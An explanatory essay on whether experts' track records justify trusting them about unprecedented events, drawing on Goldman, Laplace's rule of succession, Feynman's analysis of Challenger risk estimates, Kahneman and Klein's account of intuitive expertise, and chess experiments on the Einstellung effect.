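# Does trust in experts carry over to unprecedented situations? Experience, novelty and the forecasting of new technologies

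## How past success justifies trust in an expert

People hold most of their beliefs about medicine, bridges or the climate because an expert told them so. They can seldom follow the expert's reasoning, but they can more easily check whether the expert or others with the same training have been right before, so they rely on that. An expert's track record consists of their past predictions or decisions, checked against what happened. Philosophers ask when a track record gives someone good reason to believe the expert's next claim. Psychologists and forecasting researchers study the same question by scoring large numbers of predictions.

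It is harder to judge whether past success justifies trust in an expert when the event is unprecedented. An event is unprecedented when no past cases resemble it closely enough, in the causes that matter, to estimate its probability from how often they occurred. The first nuclear chain reaction was unprecedented, and an AI system capable of transforming the economy would be too. Novelty is a matter of degree, and few events lack precedent in every respect. Governments and companies still have to prepare for such events, so they turn to specialists whose past successes were all on other questions.

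NASA faced a small version of the problem in January 1986, when it had to decide whether to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger in much colder weather than at any earlier launch. Engineers warned against it because they were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, which had eroded on previous flights. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe, and managers overruled them. An outsider who knew nothing about rubber and went by results would have sided with the managers, because NASA had approved 24 Shuttle flights and all of them had come back. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died.

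### What a layperson has to go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is always blind. Others, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that people may accept what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Goldman points out that this default doesn't help when experts disagree, because the novice cannot believe both. The novice needs evidence about the experts themselves, and Goldman lists five sources: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

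An expert's arguments give a novice only limited help in deciding whom to trust, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. If one side in a debate answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the novice has some evidence that the first side knows more. But a well-coached speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

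Goldman uses probability theory to show when agreement among experts counts as evidence. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement should raise the novice's confidence only if, given that X believes the claim, Y is more likely to believe it when it is true than when it is false. A guru's followers fail this test because they agree with the guru whether or not the claim is true, so even a thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's own word. Scientists who criticise one another's work usually pass it, at least in part. But Goldman notes that people in the same field very often take their views from some common third party, so counting how many experts agree can mislead. Credentials have the same problem, because an examiner who passes a student is largely certifying that the student agrees with the examiner.

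An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows this has grounds to give less weight to company-sponsored research. A bias shared across a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to detect.

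Goldman writes that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about an expert. He argues that novices can check some past answers that they could not have judged at the time, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain at another. In his example, only an astronomer could say in 2000 whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly makes statements of this sort, and repeatedly turns out to be right, must have some knowledge or method that other people lack. A novice can infer this without acquiring the knowledge. Luck is a poor explanation when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective drug out of thousands. The inference also extends to people trained by proven experts, who probably have some of the same ability.

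Goldman acknowledges that most novices, most of the time, cannot check an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot look up the records of two opposing witnesses.

One of Goldman's examples concerns an unprecedented event. When rocket scientists first tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon, they could have chosen from indefinitely many sequences of steps, so choosing one that worked could hardly have been luck. But novices could draw that conclusion only after the landing. Beforehand, they had the scientists' record on other, easier flights and had to judge whether it carried over. Goldman's definition of an expert does not help them make that judgment. He defines an expert as someone with a large fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions in that domain, but he does not tell novices how to recognise a question that falls outside it.

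Trust can come to follow accuracy even when nobody reasons about track records. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, took the judgements of 376 people on 1,200 general-knowledge claims and turned each person into a simulated agent. In every round, each agent picked a claim at random, consulted another agent, learned the truth, and became slightly more likely to consult whichever of the two had come closer to it. Over up to 1,000 rounds, the agents increasingly consulted those with the best overall scores, and did so faster when they pooled their experience into a shared reputation. Douven and Kriegeskorte present this as a description of how trust can arise and leave open when it is justified. Their set-up also made learning easier, because each new claim was drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, so an agent who had been a good informant so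 far was likely to be a good one next time.

### From the record to the next question

Outside a simulation, nobody can guarantee that an expert's new questions come from the same pool as her old ones. Going from "she has been right" to "she will be right about this" is an induction that treats the new question as the same kind as the old ones. Probability theorists call this condition exchangeability. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, defines a series of outcomes as exchangeable if its probability stays the same when the outcomes are reordered. For example, two right answers followed by a wrong one must be as probable as a wrong answer followed by two right ones.

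Suppose every question an expert has ever faced, including the new one, were written on a card and the cards were shuffled. If nothing about the new question suggests a different rate of success, the expert's record applies to it in full. If something does, for example because the question is harder or concerns a machine nobody has built, then its place in the series matters and the past rate is no longer a safe guide. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the extreme case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). If someone changes the coin at every throw, he wrote, the past throws shed no light on the next, and it would be absurd to take account of them.

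The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience cannot prove that a new question is like the old ones. Even if the future has always resembled the past until now, we can extend that pattern to the next case only by assuming the resemblance we want to prove. As the philosopher Gerhard Schurz says, using induction's past success to justify induction is circular. Hume's argument applies to tomorrow's sunrise as much as to a new technology, so it gives no special reason to distrust experts on new things. It shows only that the judgement that the next question is like the earlier ones must rest on something other than the expert's record, however long that record is.

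Given that judgement, arithmetic can do the rest. Zabell thinks Hume may have prompted the mathematics: Hume published his best-known statement of the problem in 1748, and Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, wrote a proof of one of his rules of probability in a notebook at some point between 1746 and 1749. Laplace arrived at the same methods later and apparently on his own. The result that bears his name, the rule of succession, gives the probability of success on the next trial after *s* successes in *n* trials:

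(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule of succession assumes that the trials share one unknown success rate and are otherwise independent, and that before the first trial every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row would be *pⁿ*, so after such a run each rate *p* has a weight proportional to *pⁿ*. Averaging *p* with those weights gives the probability that the next trial succeeds, which is 1/(*n* + 2) divided by 1/(*n* + 1), or (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the same formula for an unbroken run. The formula is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count and taking the proportion of successes. With no trials, it gives one half.

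Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. Taking 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. People have mocked him for it ever since, but they tend to leave out his next sentence, in which he added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. He meant the rule for people who know only how many times the sun has risen.

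### Twenty-four flights

Before Challenger's last launch, space shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flight a 25/26 chance of returning safely, so the chance of loss is a little under 4%.

NASA's managers had a very different number. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and in an appendix to its report he compared the estimates in circulation. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he observed, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. (Recollections of the official number vary. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, from 1996,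 NASA's director of shuttle operations gave it as 1 in 10,000.)

The closest Feynman comes to deriving the engineers' failure rate of 1 in 100 is a tally by the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Because many of those were early faults in new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that special care over parts and inspection could bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. He doubted that the technology of the day could reach 1 in 1,000. Engineers' estimates for the main engines alone also varied, from 1 in 10,000 at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, to 1 in 300 at NASA's Marshall centre and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant.

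The managers based their figure on what NASA called engineering judgement. NASA officials argued that failure rates from unmanned rockets did not apply, because on a crewed vehicle the probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. According to Jones, an early study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. A later internal analysis at the Johnson Space Center put the probability of booster failure, which destroyed Challenger, at 1 in 100,000.

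The 24 safe flights lent the managers hardly any support. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, 24 safe flights in a row were practically certain. If it was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of such a run was still 79%. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of less than 1.3, although the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

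Later analysis suggests the run of safe flights was lucky. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report NASA's retrospective estimates, which put the risk of loss per flight at 1 in 12 before the first flight and later at 1 in 10. At 1 in 10, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss is about 8%. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's safety did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk.

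Laplace's rule came closer than the managers did, although it uses no information about rockets. This is weak evidence for the rule, because it would have given the same 1/26 for an airliner or a lift after 24 safe trips, and one accident cannot settle whether 1 in 26 or 1 in 100 was the better estimate. The retrospective figures also draw on knowledge of two accidents that happened after 1985. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before the 25th flight would have put the risk about five times too low.

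The rule also depends on exchangeability, and here the record was misleading in two ways. The 25th launch differed from the others in temperature, and the engineers had reason to think temperature mattered. The 24 successes also included several flights on which hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which the design did not allow for at all. Officials noted that on one flight the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. He compared the reasoning to taking comfort from a first safe shot at Russian roulette. Anyone who had scored the flights by the state of the seals, as well as by whether the crew came home, would have counted several of them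 as partial failures.

### When the question may be of a new kind

In most real cases a layperson is neither sure that the new question resembles the old ones nor sure that it does not. A small calculation brings out how much depends on this. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on familiar yes/no questions and does no better than a coin on alien ones. Suppose also that the chance of the new question's being familiar is 0.3. The expert's expected reliability is then

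0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

If the expert is equally reliable whichever answer is true, a "yes" multiplies the listener's odds on "yes" by the expert's chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. That factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9, on a familiar question and 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6, on the doubtful one. A listener who first gave the claim a 10% chance would raise that to 50% in the familiar case and to about 15% in the doubtful one.

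Testing the expert on another thousand familiar questions would make the 90% figure more certain, but it would not change the 0.3 probability that the new question resembles the old ones. Most disputes about experts and new technologies are about that probability, even when the parties argue over the expert's credentials. The expert could also do worse than chance on unfamiliar questions. If old habits mislead the expert, who is then right only 30% of the time on such questions, expected reliability falls to 0.48, and the expert's "yes" becomes a very slight reason to believe "no".

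### Keeping score in probabilities

Experts on uncertain matters often do better to give a probability than a yes or no, and researchers then need a way to score their answers. One test is calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. The other common measure is the Brier score, which Douven and Kriegeskorte also used. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

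If Ann gives a 70% chance to each of ten events and seven happen, she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10, or 0.21. Ben gives 90% to the seven events that happen and 20% to the three that do not. His calibration on this small sample is slightly off, since everything he rated at 90% happened and nothing he rated at 20% did. His Brier score is still much better than Ann's, at (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04)/10, or 0.019, because he could tell which events would happen, while she knew only how often such events happen.

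The Brier score distinguishes poorly between forecasters of rare disasters. If NASA's managers and engineers had each stated their probability of loss before each of the 25 flights, the managers would have scored 0.0400 and the engineers 0.0393, even though their estimates differed a thousandfold. For an event that can happen only once, there is only one outcome to score, and it comes too late to help anyone decide whom to believe. An expert's track record must therefore come from other questions, and someone must judge whether it carries over.

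Four views compete on how to make that judgement, or whether anyone can:

- Trust in an expert ends where the expert's experience ends, because sound intuition develops only in regular settings that give good feedback.
- Knowledge of causes carries over to new cases, so a specialist who understands how something works can speak with authority about what it has never yet done.
- Past cases still guide forecasts of new events, provided the forecaster can find the right class of cases to compare, which is often the hard part.
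- No probability for an unprecedented event deserves trust, whoever states it, and people should choose plans that do not depend on one.

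## The view that trust ends where the expert's experience ends

A fire commander who has handled hundreds of house fires has earned people's trust on house fires. On the first of the four views, that trust does not extend to a kind of fire nobody has fought, because the commander's skill consists of what he or she learned from earlier fires. Experts can also learn from other people's experience. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they see patients, and trainee pilots practise for many different circumstances in flight simulators. But on this view, someone must have met such cases before anyone could teach them, and nobody has met an unprecedented event.

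Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree, worked out the reasoning behind this view most carefully. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how people's quick judgements go wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals who make them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their evidence and found that they agreed about when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Their argument covers only intuition, so anyone who applies it to everything an expert says goes further than they did.

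### Intuition as recognition

The view started from research on chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that grandmasters quickly pick out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight, and that a strong player needs about ten years of serious play to learn that many. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and that experts use the same process by which anyone recognises a dog or a tired friend. A cue in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer.

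In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies decide what to do when they have no time to compare alternatives. The researchers expected a commander to narrow the choice to two options and weigh them. Most commanders thought of only one. Klein calls what they did recognition-primed decision-making, and it goes in steps:

1. The commander recognises the fire as one of a familiar type, using patterns from ten years or more of real fires and of thinking and talking about others.
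2. A plausible course of action comes to mind with the recognition.
3. The commander imagines carrying it out, to see whether it would work in this building.
4. If it would, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it, and if that proves difficult, turns to the next most plausible action and imagines that one.

The commander relies on past fires at every step, including the third, which looks most like independent reasoning. The commander's sense of how flames will spread, or how a house looks before it collapses, comes from the same remembered patterns as the original idea. If the fire only resembles a familiar type, the commander may choose the wrong action and then imagine it succeeding.

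Experts often cannot say which cues they use, so they can't easily check whether a new case has them. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not explain how. The researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on her experience with adults would sometimes have drawn the wrong conclusion about a baby.

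### What an expert needs in order to learn

Kahneman and Klein argue that if skilled intuition is recognition, it can develop only when the environment contains valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

They use "validity" to mean a stable relationship between cues that someone could in principle identify and what happens next. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it falls down. Public information about a company probably does not indicate where its share price will go, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. A valid environment can still be uncertain. For example, good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they get better at finding favourable bets.

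A person needs long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback to learn the cues. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" when their feedback teaches the wrong lesson. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then moved on to the next bed without washing his hands. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. In a more ordinary case from Larrick and Feiler, a manager sees how the people she hired turn out but never learns how the rejected candidates would have done, so she cannot tell whether her way of choosing works.

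An expert facing a novel situation has had no opportunity to learn its patterns, even if the environment is perfectly regular. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper where the heat shielding around the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Heat affects the supports in the same way as always, and the building may well give signs that it is about to fail. But the firefighters have never had a chance to learn those signs, because the patterns they know come from buildings with intact shielding. The example is an illustration that relies on Kahneman and Klein's account of recognition, and they give no data on what any crew in that position judged.

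The example also separates two reasons for distrusting an expert that people tend to confuse: the field may offer little to learn, or the expert may have had too few cases to learn from. More experience would not help a share trader much, but it would help the firefighters a great deal if skyscraper fires were common. An unprecedented event always gives the second reason for distrust, because there are no past cases, and it may also give the first.

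Replacing the expert with a statistical formula does not solve the problem. Formulas often outperform professionals where cues are weak, largely because they weight the cues more consistently. But, as Kahneman and Klein note, building one requires a body of similar cases and some assurance that conditions will not change enough to make it obsolete.

### Boundaries inside a profession

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of many occupations and sorted them by how well experienced people performed. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The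 occupations with good results tended to offer predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, and to deal with things that do not change while the expert examines them.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they did well at some parts of their work and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will prosper but have no skill at judging, from the same files, whether its shares are underpriced.

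An expert's track record therefore needs to be broken down by task before anyone relies on it. Weather forecasters are a standard example of well-calibrated experts. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. But forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail. Even for hail, which is not unprecedented, a listener who knew only the forecaster's overall score would trust the forecast too much.

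The limits of a person's skill may not match the limits of their field. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts making judgements in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it, as the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling did when he promoted vitamin C as a cure for cancer. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, replies that Ballantyne draws the borders between fields too sharply. A blood specialist can contribute something essential to a cancer patient's treatment without claiming to be a cancer specialist, because the two specialists' skills overlap. Both philosophers discuss experts who move into a field that already has its own experts, so an outsider can check Pauling's claims with oncologists. With an unprecedented event, there may be no better-qualified group to ask, and so no obvious sign that the expert has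 gone too far.

Experts may also not notice when their judgments go beyond what their experience supports. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from an interview, field tests and other observations, and he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate, which he called the illusion of validity.

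Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that people feel confident when their information is consistent, whether or not it is reliable, so a small amount of repetitive evidence can produce a firm belief. A hunch based on years of learning feels the same as one based on a crude shortcut. An expert in a new situation still has hunches and plenty of consistent information, but cannot tell from the hunches themselves that they are unreliable.

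Extra knowledge does not reliably correct overconfidence, even within an expert's own field. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which information technology professionals and undergraduates estimated quantities such as the percentage of Americans who used online banking in January 2001. For each quantity, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. The professionals estimated more accurately but gave narrower ranges, and both groups' ranges contained the true figure less than half the time.

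### Political experts and newspaper readers

The best-known evidence about experts in a low-validity setting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who published his results in 2005. He compared the accuracy of long-term strategic and economic forecasts by highly educated, experienced experts with that of forecasts by people without such training. According to Kahneman and Klein, the results after fifteen years showed that the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler put political pundits marginally ahead of novices. Tetlock also found that the experts kept their theories when events proved their predictions wrong. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* cites this result as an example of people ignoring evidence against a firmly held opinion.

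Kahneman and Klein argue that so many able people fail so consistently at forecasting because large historical developments are probably too complex for anyone to predict far ahead. They ask the reader to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody could have predicted.

Their conclusion is stronger than Tetlock's comparison can support. He showed that training and experience added little, but some people or methods might still do better. Later contests identified people, known as superforecasters, who were unusually accurate on shorter-run political questions. Tetlock's result also doesn't show how much novelty matters by itself. As Larrick and Feiler note, political events often combine conditions in a way that leaves no sample of comparable cases, so Tetlock's experts may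 have lacked both valid cues and any chance to learn them. To find out how novelty affects an expert in a regular environment, researchers have to change a task that the expert does well.

### Changing a task the expert does well

Chase and Simon briefly showed people a chessboard and asked them to reconstruct the position from memory. Masters recalled positions from real games more accurately than novices did, but they had no advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. The board, the pieces and the rules were the same, so the masters had lost only the familiar patterns. This fits the idea of expertise as recognition very well, but the experiment tested memory, and the players did not have to choose a move in a random position.

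In 1989 the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the new versions against a computer. Changes to the look of the game hurt novices more, while changes to its deep structure hurt experts more, presumably because their old procedures had become automatic and were hard to stop using. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices, though their lead was smaller.

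Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts, so experiments that change the rules show only that skill transfers imperfectly between domains. They make the same objection to a study in which waitresses and bartenders judged the angle of the liquid in a tilted glass less accurately than people with less experience of serving drinks. To test whether knowledge could hinder experts in their own domain, they kept the rules of chess unchanged and gave strong players positions with two solutions, one familiar and one better.

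In their first experiment, the familiar solution was smothered mate, a sequence taught to all young players, which won in five moves. A less familiar sequence won in three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. All the grandmasters found it, but half the international masters, most of the masters and all the candidate masters settled for smothered mate. The researchers then moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked, and every player who had missed the shorter win found it.

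A second experiment used four harder positions and an easy one, with 36 strong players and the more natural instruction to find the best move. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the positions and both solutions to 12 other experts and asked how many players at each level would find the better one. The experts guessed far too high:

| Task | Players | Found the better solution | Other experts' guess |
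|---|---|---|---|
| Smothered-mate position | International masters | 50% | 86% |
| Smothered-mate position | Masters | 18% | 74% |
| Smothered-mate position | Candidate masters | 0% | 59% |
| Four harder positions | Grandmasters and international masters | 92% | 97% |
| Four harder positions | Masters | 69% | 89% |
| Four harder positions | Candidate masters | 35% | 73% |

To measure the size of the effect, the researchers gave 24 weaker players the versions without the familiar solution. When the familiar solution was present, the strong players did about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill did without it. With a gap that wide, the weaker player would normally have no chance of winning a game. Greater skill gave some protection. For a player rated 100 points lower, the odds of finding the better solution were lower by a factor of 3.67 in the first experiment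 and 1.82 in the second.

The experts' knowledge had not made them worse than amateurs. The weaker players had an easier task because they had nothing to distract them. On the easy position, which both groups saw with the familiar solution present, all the strong players found the better move, but fewer than half the average players did. The experts who missed the better solution also searched for an alternative after spotting the familiar one, and they spent about as long on it as those who succeeded, typically less than half a minute. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* argues that such failures happen because a person's first idea biases their attention, so they don't notice alternatives.

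A third experiment came closer to the situation of an expert who must decide whether an old lesson still applies. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one line of play and showed them three positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, one crucial detail had changed and the plan failed. All 12 players got both right, as the researchers expected, since both positions were well known. The third position kept that change but had several other differences that made the plan work again. Only four players, all grandmasters, found it. Most of the others mentioned the right plan but dismissed it, because they had learned that the changed detail ruled it out.

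### Researchers outside their own area

Chess problems have a correct answer and a fixed set of moves. Schraagen (1990), *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, used a task more like the work that governments ask specialists to do. Participants had to design a study for a cola manufacturer that wanted to know exactly what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Four had at least ten years' experience designing experiments on the senses, and three had at least ten years' experience designing experiments in other areas of psychology. The others were three graduate students and nine undergraduates.

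The researchers from other areas first worked out the problem, then chose a type of experiment, filled in the details and checked them against general principles of design. They moved between these stages in an order that fitted the same model as the taste specialists', while the undergraduates' moves looked close to random. They came up with three designs each on average, against 4.2 for the specialists and one for the undergraduates. They also made up for missing knowledge by imagining how the experiment would run. They did this 3.3 times each on average, compared with 0.5 times for the specialists, who could mostly use procedures they already knew.

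The outsiders' designs were much worse. Schraagen (1993), in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, concluded that when experts face a new problem, the form of their reasoning stays intact but its content suffers. Schunn and Anderson, in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, add that other taste specialists had rated the designs, and that the outsiders' plans were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. Each expert group had only three or four people, so the averages are weak evidence.

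Schunn and Anderson describe a similar study from 1983 that found the same division. James Voss and his colleagues asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and to say how they would raise poor crop yields. Political scientists spent a good deal of time defining the problem and proposed a few general solutions, whether they specialised in the Soviet Union or in other regions, but only the specialists on the Soviet Union supported their solutions with long chains of argument. Training in political science had helped even with an unfamiliar country. Chemists performed no differently from undergraduates, so their training in science had not helped them with a political problem.

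These results pose a particular difficulty for laypeople. As the previous section described, a novice can learn little from an expert's arguments. Experts in an unfamiliar area still have the orderly approach, sensible general principles and air of knowing how such things are done that a novice can see, but they lack the practical detail that only another specialist would notice. Long experience may not supply that detail. In a later study, *Representatie van onderzoeksparadigma's als functie van bekendheid met onderzoek*, Schraagen (1992) found that experts only slightly outside their area had to fall back on general knowledge, and that people with thirty years' experience did not differ from people with three.

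Still, the experiments do not support the most literal form of this view, that experts outside their experience are no better than anyone else. This was true of chess players shown random positions and of the chemists, but the bridge players, the researchers from other areas and the political scientists all kept some advantage over novices, though less than on familiar tasks. Trust in them should fall as the task changes, by an amount that depends on which parts of their knowledge the new task still uses.

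### Whether experts notice that a case is new

Klein regards the ability to recognize an anomalous situation as a mark of real expertise, which is his reply to the claim that experts cross the boundary without knowing it. Some physicians, sensing that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category, stop relying on recognition and search deliberately for the diagnosis. He finds that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer knows when to call in a chemical engineer, or a structural engineer who works with other materials. If experts can do this reliably, outsiders don't need to locate the boundary themselves, because the expert will point it out.

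Kahneman accepted that some experts can recognise a new situation, and he and Klein reconciled this with what they had written about confidence. A physician who notices an odd combination of symptoms is detecting a broken pattern in the world, which experience teaches people to do. People are bad at the different task of judging whether their own hunches came from skill or from a shortcut. Kahneman and Klein add that experts who know their limits tend to work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. The finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts Kahneman had in mind get late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgements. Kahneman and Klein present this contrast as an impression from their careers and give no figures for how often either group recognises a new situation.

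The altered tasks give Klein partial support. Halfway through imagining his cola experiment, one of Schraagen's researchers realised that the taste of one drink might affect the next. He wondered whether the tasters should eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral, and said that he was no expert in that area. This is what Klein would predict. The researcher could not supply the missing knowledge, but he knew what it was, and a listener would have known whom to ask next.

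In the first two chess experiments the familiar solution did win, so nothing prompted the players to think anything was wrong. These experiments therefore do not test whether experts notice anomalies, but they do show that an expert's failure to raise an alarm is poor evidence that all is well. The 12 experts' guesses about how often their fellow players would be caught out were also far off. The third experiment is stronger evidence against Klein. All the players knew the crucial detail and took account of it, but it misled most of them. They had noticed a departure from the standard position and misjudged what it meant once the other pieces had moved.

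Telling an expert that a case is new may help. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which consumers read about a new allergy medicine. Those who already knew a lot about the subject learned less about the medicine's features than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed there was nothing more to learn. When the material signalled that the product was new, the knowledgeable consumers paid close attention and learned more than the others. The participants were shoppers rather than professionals, but the result suggests that prior knowledge can hinder or help people learning about the same new product, depending on whether they recognise it as new.

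None of these researchers ran the most direct test of Klein's claim, which would be to give experts a mixture of familiar and new cases, ask them which were which, and score the answers. Without that test, the fairest reading is that experts are more reliable when they say a situation is new to them than when they report nothing unusual. Specialists in a field with good feedback have the skill to detect a mismatch with what they know, as did the engineers who worried about the cold before Challenger's last launch. But if they report nothing unusual, they may have either recognised a familiar case or mistaken a new one for it.

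Even a dependable warning would only show people where recognition stops working. The firefighter who senses that something is wrong with the skyscraper can order everyone out, which may be all that the crew needs. A government that wants to know the likelihood of an unprecedented event also needs a forecast, and the expert would have to base it on something other than remembered cases. Kahneman and Klein's argument does not rule this out, because it deals with judgements that come to mind unprompted, not with calculations such as an engineer's estimate of how long unprotected supports will stand up to a fire.

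## The view that knowledge of causes carries over to new cases

The firefighters in the burning skyscraper have never seen a building with damaged heat shielding collapse. A structural engineer may not have seen one either, but she can calculate roughly how long the supports will last. She knows the load on each support from the drawings, and how steel weakens as it heats up from other engineers' furnace tests. On the second view, specialists like her deserve trust about unprecedented events because they reason from tested knowledge of causes and don't need experience of a similar case.

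Knowledge of causes can sometimes show whether a new case is like the old ones, which an expert's track record cannot do. Someone who knows what makes a support buckle also knows which differences between buildings matter. A steel beam in a laboratory furnace looks nothing like a skyscraper, but the two are similar in the respects that determine how long the steel will hold.

### Knowing why a method works

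In 1986 the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine from adaptive expertise. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can adjust them or invent new ones when conditions change. Imagine two bakers who make equally good bread at sea level. If both move to a mountain town, their dough will rise too fast. The baker who only memorised the recipe won't know what to do. The one who knows that yeast makes gas, and that gas expands more when the air pressure is low, can try using less yeast, although she has never baked at altitude.

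Before the move, a customer could not have told the bakers apart by their bread. The customer would have learned more by asking them why a step is in the recipe and what would make it go wrong. But understanding carries over to a new case only as far as it covers the causes at work there. In Schraagen's cola experiment, the researchers from other areas were adapting in this way, but they knew too little about taste to design a good study.

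The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that scientists learn by guessing at explanations and then criticising and testing them, not by extrapolating from what they have seen. A good explanation has "reach", meaning that it applies to cases its inventors never considered. One of his examples is the seasons. Someone who had only lived in Europe, and who extrapolated from that, would expect June to be warm everywhere, but if they knew that the Earth's axis is tilted, they would expect June to be cold in Australia, because the southern half of the planet leans away from the Sun then.

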